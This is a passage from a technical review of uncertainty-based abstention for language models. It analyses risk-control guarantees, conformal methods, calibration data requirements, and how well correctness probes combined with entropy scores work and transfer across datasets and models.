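The test error rate stayed within the target every time, and the system still answered most of the questions. The large calibration set and the accurate classifier both helped. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

The same idea works for language models because the bound needs only a risk score and labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes any uncertainty score, computes an upper bound for each threshold, and picks the largest threshold that meets the target. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, use a bound corrected for multiple thresholds to label passages in which a model quotes the Qur'an or Hadith, a task where wrong answers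 are especially offensive to users. Their system runs seven models and abstains when too many of them disagree with the majority label. When it abstained on 44% of the passages, 94% of the remaining labels were right, though the accuracy guaranteed by the bound is lower than this observed figure.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods start from a different kind of guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to choose a threshold so that the expected loss on the next question is at most α. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, provided that a stricter threshold never increases it. For abstention, a suitable loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right answer or abstains. With n calibration questions, the method picks the loosest threshold at which

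(number of wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is wrong. With 149 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the system may answer at most six of them wrongly, since six errors give 7/150, or 4.7%, and seven give 8/150, or 5.3%.

This method controls the share of wrong answers among all questions, including those the system declined. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers the system gives. If the system answered 45 of the 149 questions and got six wrong, its selective risk would be 13% even though the method worked as intended, and a doctor who reads only the answers would care about that 13%.

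The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration data and the new question, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many hospitals each calibrated a system this way, their average would be within the target, but a hospital with an unlucky calibration set could be well above it. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, each hospital has at most a δ chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to an error rate above the target.

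Selective risk doesn't meet the condition that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. In score A's ranking, tightening the threshold from seven answers to two raises the error rate from 14% to 50%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses. To handle selective risk, he assigns a loss of 1 − α to each wrong answer, −α to each right one and 0 to each abstention. Selective risk is within the target α when the expected loss is zero or less. With a target of 20%, a wrong answer adds 0.8 and a right one subtracts 0.2, so four right answers offset one wrong one.

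His guarantee then depends on how stable the tuning is. If removing one question from the data barely moves the threshold, the questions that happened to be in the calibration set can't have mattered much. Let K be the largest number of ranks the threshold moves when any one question is removed. The expected count can then exceed zero by at most

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1)

With α = 0.10, 149 calibration questions and an expected K of 1, β is 0.012. Angelopoulos adds β directly to the target, which would limit selective risk to 11.2%. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, argue that β has to be divided by coverage first. If the system answers 30% of the questions, the limit becomes 0.10 + 0.012/0.30, or 14%. They seem to be right, because β is an average over all questions,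 while selective risk is an average over only the answered ones. The correction matters most for systems that answer the fewest questions.

Wang and colleagues also constructed an exact example in which picking the largest passing threshold fails, even with a small safety margin built into the rule. With 25 calibration questions and a target error rate of 20%, the rule's error rate averaged 20.8% over all possible calibration sets. This small overshoot disproves the claim that such a rule always keeps the average within the target. Phillips and colleagues use a tuning rule with no safety margin and do not claim a formal guarantee.

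### What the calibration data must be like

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the questions in use come from the same source. Formally, they must be exchangeable, which means every order of the combined set is equally likely. A threshold tuned on general trivia carries no guarantee for questions about drug doses, however many trivia questions the operator used. Small changes can matter too. When Salem and colleagues changed only the prompt, to ask for reasoning, a threshold tuned to allow 10% errors allowed 20%.

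The labels also have to be right, because errors in the guarantee are defined as answers that the grader marks wrong. With 5% noise in the calibration labels, Salem and colleagues' system for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge answered 57% of the questions instead of 85%, and with 10% noise it answered only 9%. Most of the model's answers were right, so random labelling mistakes mainly turned right answers into apparent errors and made the system more cautious, which is the safer direction. A judge that accepts wrong answers would have the opposite effect, and the system would appear to meet its target while giving users more errors than the target allows.

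### When the average hides a bad subgroup

Even when the calibration data are representative, an overall error rate can hide a group for which the system is unsafe. Suppose the hospital's system answers 900 questions about adult doses and 100 about children's doses. If it gets 36 of the adult answers and 40 of the children's answers wrong, its overall error rate is 7.6%, which is within a 10% target, but its error rate for children's doses is 40%.

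Salem and colleagues' method sets a separate threshold for each group and divides δ by the number of groups so that all the bounds hold simultaneously. If a question fails its group's threshold, the method tests it against the threshold of a broader group. Questions that reach this second test are harder than average, so the method tunes the broader threshold only on questions that reach it. Groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions don't get their own threshold.

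They tested this on the 1,172 questions of ARC Challenge, with a target of 10% and δ = 0.05. The groups were easy, medium and hard questions, defined by the model's own uncertainty. They split the questions randomly into calibration and test halves 500 times:

| Model and method | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answering everything | 100% | 12.6% | 98% |
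| Qwen3-4B, one threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, group thresholds | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering everything | 100% | 17.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, group thresholds | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

The group thresholds kept every split within the target, but they made Qwen3-4B withhold many answers it could have given safely. It answered just under half of the questions and got 1.8% wrong, when 10% was allowed.

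The benefit was clearer when the mix of questions changed between calibration and testing. Calibration used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half the test questions were hard. With this change, a single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 47% of splits, while simple thresholds for each group, without the correction or the second chance, never did. This comparison somewhat favours group thresholds because the same uncertainty score defined both the groups and the risk. When Salem and colleagues used another model's score to define difficulty, the single threshold exceeded the target in 31% of splits and the group thresholds in 2%.

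The single threshold also exceeded the target in 11% of splits when the mix didn't change, although δ allows only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely reason is that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing. The test halves were also small, so the measured error rate would have exceeded 10% in some of them by chance even if the true rate was slightly lower.

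### A guarantee doesn't fix coverage

A system that never answers meets any error target, so an error guarantee doesn't ensure that a system will answer any particular number of questions. That number depends on the model's accuracy, the risk score and the amount of calibration data.

Wang and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. Their method starts from a threshold certified as safe on a separate set of questions, then loosens it by few enough steps that the extra errors can't use up the safety margin. The table compares this method, at a target of 20%, with the earlier rule from their counterexample, which has no such certificate. Each cell gives coverage and then the error rate among the answers, over 100 random splits.

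| Model and question set | Earlier rule | Certified method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 99.96%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 37.0%, 20.2% | 5.8%, 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the larger model had an error rate of only about 16% when it answered almost every question, so it hardly needed to abstain. The certified method still withheld more than a fifth of its answers. Much of this came from the choice of starting threshold. When Wang and colleagues started from the certified threshold with the highest coverage instead of the one with the largest safety margin, the method answered 99.97% of the questions.

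On TriviaQA, the smallest model could answer almost no questions once its error rate had to be certified. Its risk scores may not explain this, because the AUROCs on the two question sets covered nearly the same range, about 0.79 to 0.85. The safety margin is coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and the actual error rate. With a 20% target, a threshold that answers 5% of questions with no errors has a margin of only 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, while one that answers 40% with 10% errors has a margin of 0.04. An error rate is therefore hard to certify when a model can answer few questions safely, even if those answers are very accurate. The method itself may also account for some of the lost coverage, since versions of an older technique, Learn then Test, answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons.

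A weak score has the same effect. Salem and colleagues tested several scores with the same single-threshold method, using Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge. With the negative log-probability of the chosen option, the system answered 84.9% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With a classifier trained to combine several scores, it answered 77.2% with the same error rate. With a linear correctness probe, it answered only 5.0% and got 1.3% of those wrong, so the probe would look like the best of the three if judged by error rate alone.

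The probe's coverage was probably low because it ranked too many wrong answers among its safest, as score A does with the wrong answer at rank 2. With a target of 10%, a few such errors are enough to rule out almost every threshold. Salem and colleagues instead attribute the low coverage to badly calibrated confidence estimates. If "calibrated" has its usual meaning, that is probably not the cause, because they placed their candidate thresholds at evenly spaced positions in the ranking of questions. Multiplying or stretching the probe's scores would therefore not have changed which questions the system answered.

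## How much did the combination improve in the main experiment?

Phillips and colleagues at Oxford published the main test of the combination in March 2026. On general trivia, adding a correctness probe greatly improved the two entropy scores that take little compute, sequence NLL and the semantic entropy probe (SEP). It made much less difference to semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and on biomedical questions it lowered that score's average AUROC.

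### The experiment

Phillips and colleagues tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They gave every model the same 2,000 questions, 1,000 drawn at random from TriviaQA and 1,000 from the biomedical benchmark BioASQ. On a third dataset, MedicalQA, nearly every score did worse.

Each model answered every question at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and a judge model marked these answers right or wrong. Phillips and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten more answers per question, which each model gave at a temperature of 1. They used 700 of the 1,000 questions to train the probes and the combiner, 150 to set the threshold and 150 to test the result. Each of the three sets had the same proportion of right answers.

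Both the correctness probe and the SEP are logistic regressions on the hidden state just before the answer begins. The layer for each was chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training questions. The SEP was trained to predict whether a question's entropy was above the median for the training questions. If more than half of those questions have zero entropy, the median is zero, and the SEP is predicting whether the samples disagree at all.

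The models made plenty of errors to detect. They correctly answered 52.3% (Qwen) to 71.5% (Ministral) of the questions on TriviaQA and 36.4% (Gemma) to 50.3% (Ministral) on BioASQ.

### What the probe adds when entropy is zero

Phillips and colleagues illustrate the case for combining the two scores with a scatter plot of Qwen's semantic entropy against the probe's score. The questions with zero entropy all lie along one edge of the plot, spread out by their different probe scores. With ten samples, semantic entropy can take at most 42 values, one for each possible set of cluster sizes. The probe's output can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can break almost every tie.

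The two scores have correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA, so a question's place in one ranking accounts for only 12% to 29% of the variation in its place in the other. Combining them could therefore help, but only if, when one score ties, the other tends to rank the wrong answers as riskier. This apparently happened for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the AUROC was 0.844 for semantic entropy, 0.888 for the probe and 0.910 for the two together.

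### TriviaQA

The averages below are calculated from the figures that Phillips and colleagues report for each of the four models. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for E-AURC (excess area under the risk-coverage curve) and TCE (target calibration error).

| Score on TriviaQA | AUROC, alone | AUROC, with probe | E-AURC, alone | E-AURC, with probe | TCE, alone | TCE, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
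| Sequence NLL | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.217 | 0.099 | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| SEP | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.122 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| Correctness probe | 0.80 | – | 0.103 | – | 0.061 | – |

Sequence NLL improved the most when combined with the probe, but the combination was barely better than the probe alone, with an average AUROC of 0.806 compared with 0.801. For Gemma, sequence NLL alone was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.504, so it could add little to the probe. For Ministral, sequence NLL alone did better than the probe, with 0.783 compared with 0.750, but the combination reached only 0.753.

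The SEP and the correctness probe are a better example of complementary signals. In all four models, combining them gave a higher AUROC than either one alone. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.723 for the SEP, 0.813 for the probe and 0.836 for the combination.

With full semantic entropy, the combination raised AUROC by 0.066 for Qwen and 0.033 for Gemma but lowered it by 0.021 for Llama and 0.027 for Ministral, so the average gain was small.

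Average TCE improved from 0.084 to 0.053 because Gemma's fell from 0.215 to 0.057. Averaged over the other three models, TCE rose slightly, from 0.041 to 0.052. Gemma got 44.4% of its answers wrong, so a system that abstained at every target would have a TCE of about 0.444 − 0.175 = 0.269. Gemma's TCE of 0.215 with semantic entropy alone suggests that no threshold met the stricter targets. If so, adding the probe turned a system that mostly refused to answer into one whose error rate was typically within six percentage points of the target.

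The risk-coverage curves also differ between models. Phillips and colleagues call error rates of at most 15% the "high-trust regime". For Llama, semantic entropy alone reached this regime at a useful coverage. For Ministral, they report that the probe combined with the SEP gave the best trade-off and that the entropy scores had a higher risk floor. Over the whole curve, though, Ministral's E-AURC was slightly lower for semantic entropy alone, at 0.066 compared with 0.069.

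### BioASQ

The gains were smaller on biomedical questions, and the average AUROC of semantic entropy fell.

| Score on BioASQ | AUROC, alone | AUROC, with probe | E-AURC, alone | E-AURC, with probe | TCE, alone | TCE, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence NLL | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.278 | 0.158 |
| SEP | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.187 | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.109 | 0.156 |
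| Correctness probe | 0.72 | – | 0.186 | – | 0.215 | – |

Adding the probe again helped sequence NLL the most. With sequence NLL alone, Gemma's TCE was 0.465, almost exactly what it would be if the system never answered. Adding the probe lowered it to 0.095. Here, adding sequence NLL to the probe also lowered TCE in all four models, so sequence NLL contributed something the probe lacked.

The merged score had a higher average AUROC (0.732) than the SEP (0.723) or the correctness probe (0.721), but it did not beat the better of the two in any individual model. The probe was better for Qwen and the SEP was better for the other three models, so merging protected against picking the wrong score. Using the better score for each model would have given an average of 0.745, although that figure is optimistic because the choice is based on the test results.

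Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC for Llama, Gemma and Ministral, and raised it by only 0.005 for Qwen. The average TCE got worse only because of Qwen, whose TCE rose from 0.197 to 0.389. The average for the other three models barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.078.

Qwen got 59.6% of its BioASQ answers wrong, so never answering would give a TCE of about 0.42. The merged score's TCE of 0.389 probably means that the system abstained on every question at most of the targets. The probe alone had the same TCE, so the problem seems to come from the probe. A doctor using such a system would see few wrong answers because it would rarely answer.

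### A risk floor and a single answer

Phillips and colleagues use Ministral on BioASQ as their example of a risk floor. In this case, adding the probe to semantic entropy improved E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114 and TCE from 0.071 to 0.061, but worsened AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791.

These results are compatible because E-AURC gives much more weight to errors among the answers ranked safest. With 150 test questions, a wrong answer ranked first adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/150)/150, or 0.037, to the area under the risk-coverage curve. A wrong answer ranked ninth adds 0.019. Moving one wrong answer from first place to ninth, past eight correct ones, would account for the whole improvement in E-AURC.

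The same move would hardly affect AUROC. Ministral had about 75 right and 75 wrong answers in the test set, which makes about 5,625 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the move would correct the order of only eight pairs. The fall in AUROC is equivalent to about 112 pairs changing from the correct order to the wrong one. So the merged score may have moved one or two errors away from the safe end of the ranking while making the rest of the ranking slightly worse.

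That would be a good tradeoff for a user who tolerates few errors, but one or two answers are weak evidence. Semantic entropy's E-AURC might also have been lower or higher if its tied questions had been in a different order.

### How the summary compares with the tables

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combined score generally improves both the risk-coverage trade-off and calibration compared with entropy alone. The table shows how often the combined score did better than entropy alone across the eight pairs of a model and a dataset on TriviaQA and BioASQ.

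| Entropy score | AUROC | AUPRC | E-AURC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence NLL | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| SEP | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Semantic entropy | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the fraction of answers flagged as risky that are wrong, averaged as the system flags a growing share of the errors. It therefore mostly reflects the riskiest answers, although a strict abstention threshold depends on the safest ones.

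The conclusion fits well for the two scores that take little compute, but "generally" is too strong for semantic entropy. There, the merged score was better on E-AURC in five of eight cases and on TCE in four, which is about what chance would produce.

Most of the differences from semantic entropy are also too small to interpret. Phillips and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in AUROC by resampling the 150 test questions 200 times, with repeats allowed. The standard errors were between 0.021 and 0.043 for semantic entropy and its combination with the probe. In seven of the eight pairs, the difference in AUROC was no larger than the standard error of either score. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where the combination improved AUROC by 0.066.

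Comparing a difference with these errors is somewhat too strict, because both scores used the same test questions and would partly share the same sampling error. Resampling the difference itself would have been fairer. But resampling the test questions doesn't account for how much the results would vary with a different training set or calibration set, which matters especially for TCE.

The spread reported beside each TCE doesn't help with this, because it seems to measure variation between targets rather than sampling error. Several scores have the same spread, 0.077, which is about the standard deviation of evenly spaced targets between 5% and 30%. A system with the same error rate at every target would have about that spread.

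### Did the combiner trust the probe too much?

The merged score's AUROC beat that of semantic entropy only when the probe was about as good or better by itself:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Probe | Merged | Merged minus semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | +0.066 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | +0.033 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 | +0.005 |
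| Gemma, BioASQ | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 | −0.016 |
| Ministral, BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 | −0.020 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | −0.021 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | −0.027 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 | −0.035 |

In all five cases where the combination did worse than semantic entropy alone, the probe was clearly the weaker score, and the combination's AUROC fell between those of the two scores. A combiner with good weights should mostly avoid this, since it could give a weak probe a small weight and stay close to semantic entropy.

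One possible cause is that the combiner learned from the probe's scores on the questions used to train the probe. Those scores are more accurate than the probe's scores on new questions. The pattern of losses fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the differences are small and some could be due to chance.

Their comparison of combiners makes another explanation less likely, that logistic regression was too simple to merge the scores properly. If it were, a small neural network should have done better. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, the network had the higher AUROC in 12 of 24 comparisons, logistic regression had it in eight, and they tied in four. With semantic entropy as the input, the network beat semantic entropy alone in the same three pairs as logistic regression and did worse in the same five. But the network was trained on the same overly accurate probe scores, so it would share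 any bias they cause.

Refitting the combiner on scores from probes that had not seen the questions would test whether the bias caused the five losses. If the losses shrank or disappeared, the bias was probably the cause.

### What the gains cost

Most of the clear gains came from adding the probe to sequence NLL or the SEP, the two combinations that need no extra sampling. On TriviaQA, the probe with the SEP nearly matched ten-sample semantic entropy on AUROC (0.82 against 0.83) and had a lower E-AURC (0.079 against 0.094) and TCE (0.063 against 0.084). Replacing the SEP with semantic entropy in the combination raised the AUROC by only 0.015 and left E-AURC almost unchanged. A trivia application could therefore reasonably skip the sampling.

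On BioASQ, semantic entropy, which requires sampling, did better alone than the probe combined with the SEP. Its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.73, and its TCE was much lower (0.109 against 0.179). Qwen accounts for a large part of the difference in TCE, but semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for every model. The probe with the SEP takes less compute, but it needs 700 graded answers to train the probe, as well as the 150 that set the threshold.

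### Related tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on the same models and datasets. The closest test is in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), which measured how much hidden states add to a strong baseline combining the text of the question and answer, the answer's format, token scores and agreement between samples. Li, Ma and Wang trained the combiner on scores for questions that the individual classifiers had not been trained on, which avoids the bias described above.

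The main experiment used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model read the description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist, so a real but incorrect number counted as right. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROCs, with the 95% confidence interval for the gain.

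| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

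The merged score beat both of its parts every time, including on the catalogue task, where the hidden states were clearly weaker than the baseline. Phillips and colleagues' merged score lost in that situation. The cleaner training may explain the difference, but Li and colleagues also had far more data, with about 1,750 multiple-choice answers and 8,700 catalogue answers per model, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

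The gain on the catalogue task was tiny because the baseline left almost nothing to improve. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the number in the answer already had an AUROC of 0.983. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama usually wrote an explanation, and including its full text in the baseline reduced the gain from hidden states from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token scores and sample agreement made the gain larger but the final score worse in both models. This matches the main experiment, where the probe added most to sequence NLL, the weakest entropy score. A large gain from adding a probe may just mean that the other score was poor.

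Combining the two scores can also help when neither is poor. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a probe on 4,000 questions from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. Models were allowed to say "I don't know", and each gave one greedy and five sampled answers per question. The probe learned to predict, before the model answered, whether any of the six answers would be right. The paper compared the probe with the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

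For Qwen3.5-9B, the two scores were almost equally good (AUROC 0.877 for the probe and 0.879 for the entropy). A logistic regression on both, again trained on scores for unseen questions, raised the AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.08). Since neither score was better alone, the improvement must come from their making different mistakes. But the target was easier than correctness in one respect, because a question counted as answerable even if the answer the user would see was wrong.

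Sadeghi and Becker also tried to separate errors that the model repeated in at least four of the five samples from errors it repeated at most twice. The combination changed the AUROC by between −0.03 and 0.02 across their three models, and the entropy alone did better than the probe. This is unsurprising because the two groups differ in how much the model's answers vary, which entropy measures directly. An abstaining system has to separate repeated errors from repeated right answers, which is harder, and their comparison doesn't test that.

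## Does a probe carry over to other subjects, tasks and models?

Phillips and colleagues trained each probe on questions from one dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. In practice, people ask about subjects and in formats that the training questions didn't cover, a difference researchers call distribution shift. A probe trained on trivia carries over fairly well to other factual subjects, but much less well to other answer formats or to mathematical reasoning. It has to be retrained for a different model.

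### New subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and applied it, without retraining, to five other question sets. Three covered narrow factual subjects: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won gold in a particular Olympic event. The fourth contained simple arithmetic, and the fifth was GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.

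The AUROCs in the table are averages of the figures for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The text classifier is the logistic regression on embeddings of the question, also trained on TriviaQA. For stated confidence, the model gave a percentage.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
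| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was better on TriviaQA, but the probe beat it for all six models on cities, birth years and arithmetic, and for five of the six on medals. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.586 for the probe and 0.622 for the classifier. So the activations contain some information about correctness that the classifier can't get from the question's wording.

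That information may largely be how familiar the model is with the subject, as in Cheang and colleagues' experiment. This would also explain the failure on GSM8K, where the problems don't mention obscure subjects and the difficulty lies in the calculation steps. The good result on simple arithmetic is harder to explain this way, although sums with large numbers are probably rarer in the training text too.

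Part of the probe's success may be of little use for abstention. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. The probe gave them especially low scores, which raises its AUROC, but a system doesn't need a probe to abstain when the model has already declined to answer.

On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. The hidden states did contain a usable signal, because probes trained on GSM8K predicted success with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the probes trained on trivia. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which suggests they had to answer without writing out their working. The result therefore may not apply to models that reason before answering.

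### The ranking can carry over when the threshold doesn't

An abstaining system also needs its threshold to work on the new questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used TriviaQA to choose the threshold that separates answers the probe predicts are right from those it predicts are wrong. For Ministral 8B on the city questions, the probe ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.84), but its predictions at this threshold were only 50% accurate. That is chance level, because the accuracy figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight.

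The likely reason is that nearly all the city questions scored on the same side of the cut-off. Suppose the correct answers about cities get a P(right) between 0.8 and 0.9, and the wrong ones get between 0.6 and 0.75. The ranking is perfect, but a system that answers whenever P(right) is above 0.5 would answer every question.

Across the six models, accuracy on the city questions averaged 62% when the probe and cut-off came from TriviaQA and 78% when both came from city questions. For birth years, the averages were 57% and 71%. Checking only the AUROC would have missed much of this drop in accuracy.

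### New answer formats

Srey and colleagues tested whether probes carry over when the form of the answer changes. Their seven datasets fall into three groups: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, either from the same group or from a different one.

The table shows AUROCs for six of their 19 kinds of internal signal. The first column of figures is an average over five models and the other two columns are for Qwen3-8B alone, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

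| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Another dataset, same format | Another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Ten highest token probabilities at every layer | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
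| Output entropy and two measures of variation between layers | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Hidden states and attention worked best on familiar questions and still did well on a new dataset in the same format. When the format changed, they lost most of their value. The hidden state at the last token reflects what the model has just written, which is a letter in a multiple-choice answer but may be part of a name in a trivia answer. A probe can therefore come to depend on details that don't exist in another format.

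The probe in the last row uses only three numbers and hardly lost any performance. The results only partly support Srey and colleagues' broader conclusion that structured and compressed features are more robust. The ten highest token probabilities are also a compressed feature, but they did worse across formats than the averaged hidden states. The ranking of the features also changed substantially in a repeat of the test with Gemma-3-12B, so the three-number probe may not be the best choice for another model.

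A probe with a single input carries a different risk, because it learns little more than whether a high value means "right" or "wrong". It can learn this backwards from one dataset and correctly from another, and getting it backwards turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. For this reason, Srey and colleagues warn against seeing an improvement in the results for one of the two measures of variation between layers, which had an average AUROC of 0.53 on familiar datasets but 0.66 on new formats with Qwen3-8B. A trained probe on output entropy alone averaged 0.42 across formats, so on average it rated wrong answers as safer than right ones.

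### Claims in longer texts

A paragraph can contain both true and false claims, so a system that checks long answers has to score each claim separately. Srey and colleagues asked three models to write about 500 people, places, works and events. One language model split the texts into claims, and another judged whether each was true.

They trained one group of probes on about 7,000 short answers pooled from the seven benchmarks, and another on 256 claims from a set of biographies. They tested both on eight other sets of texts: one of more biographies, and seven about artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. The table gives the average AUROC over these eight sets. Output entropy and semantic entropy needed no training.

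| Score | Training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | Short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state | Biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Output entropy and variation between layers | Short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Output entropy and variation between layers | Biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Output entropy | None | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
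| Semantic entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The three-number probe was the best trained probe in the table, but output entropy, one of its three inputs, did just as well without any training, and slightly better for Gemma. All the scores were too weak for strict abstention.

Results varied widely by subject. For Qwen3-8B, the three-number probe trained on short answers had an AUROC of 0.78 on claims about films but only 0.59 on claims about events. For Gemma, the AUROC fell to 0.51 on claims about books, which is close to chance. But 95% of Gemma's claims about books were correct, so the 0.51 is based on only about 29 wrong claims and has a standard error of almost 0.05.

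The standard for counting a claim as correct also differed between sets. For the biographies used in training, the judge compared each claim with reference evidence and rejected anything the evidence didn't fully support. It had no reference evidence for the other sets. Only 33% of Qwen's claims in the training biographies counted as correct, compared with 67% in the other biographies, although the prompts were almost the same. The two sets covered different people, but the change in grading probably explains some of the apparent loss in transfer.

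### Mathematics and step-by-step reasoning

Probes trained on mathematics work much better on mathematics problems than probes trained on trivia do. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a problem. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 and 0.79 for two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with greedy decoding. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics carries over to programming.

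A probe can become less reliable when the same model reasons for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons, and Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. The last three columns give AUROCs for the linear probe, a small neural network on the same hidden states, and a classifier based on the words in the problem.

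| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Neural network | Words of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

These figures are averages over three benchmarks, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model got about two of those wrong, so the AUROC on that benchmark is mostly noise. But a larger test, on 2,975 problems from American school competitions, supports the downward trend. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

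Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the hidden states reflected how hard people find a problem at every level of reasoning effort, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. But as the model reasons longer, it solves more of the problems that people find hard, so human difficulty becomes a weaker predictor of which problems it will get wrong. The probe also reads the hidden state before the reasoning begins, so it can't detect mistakes that the model makes or corrects later.

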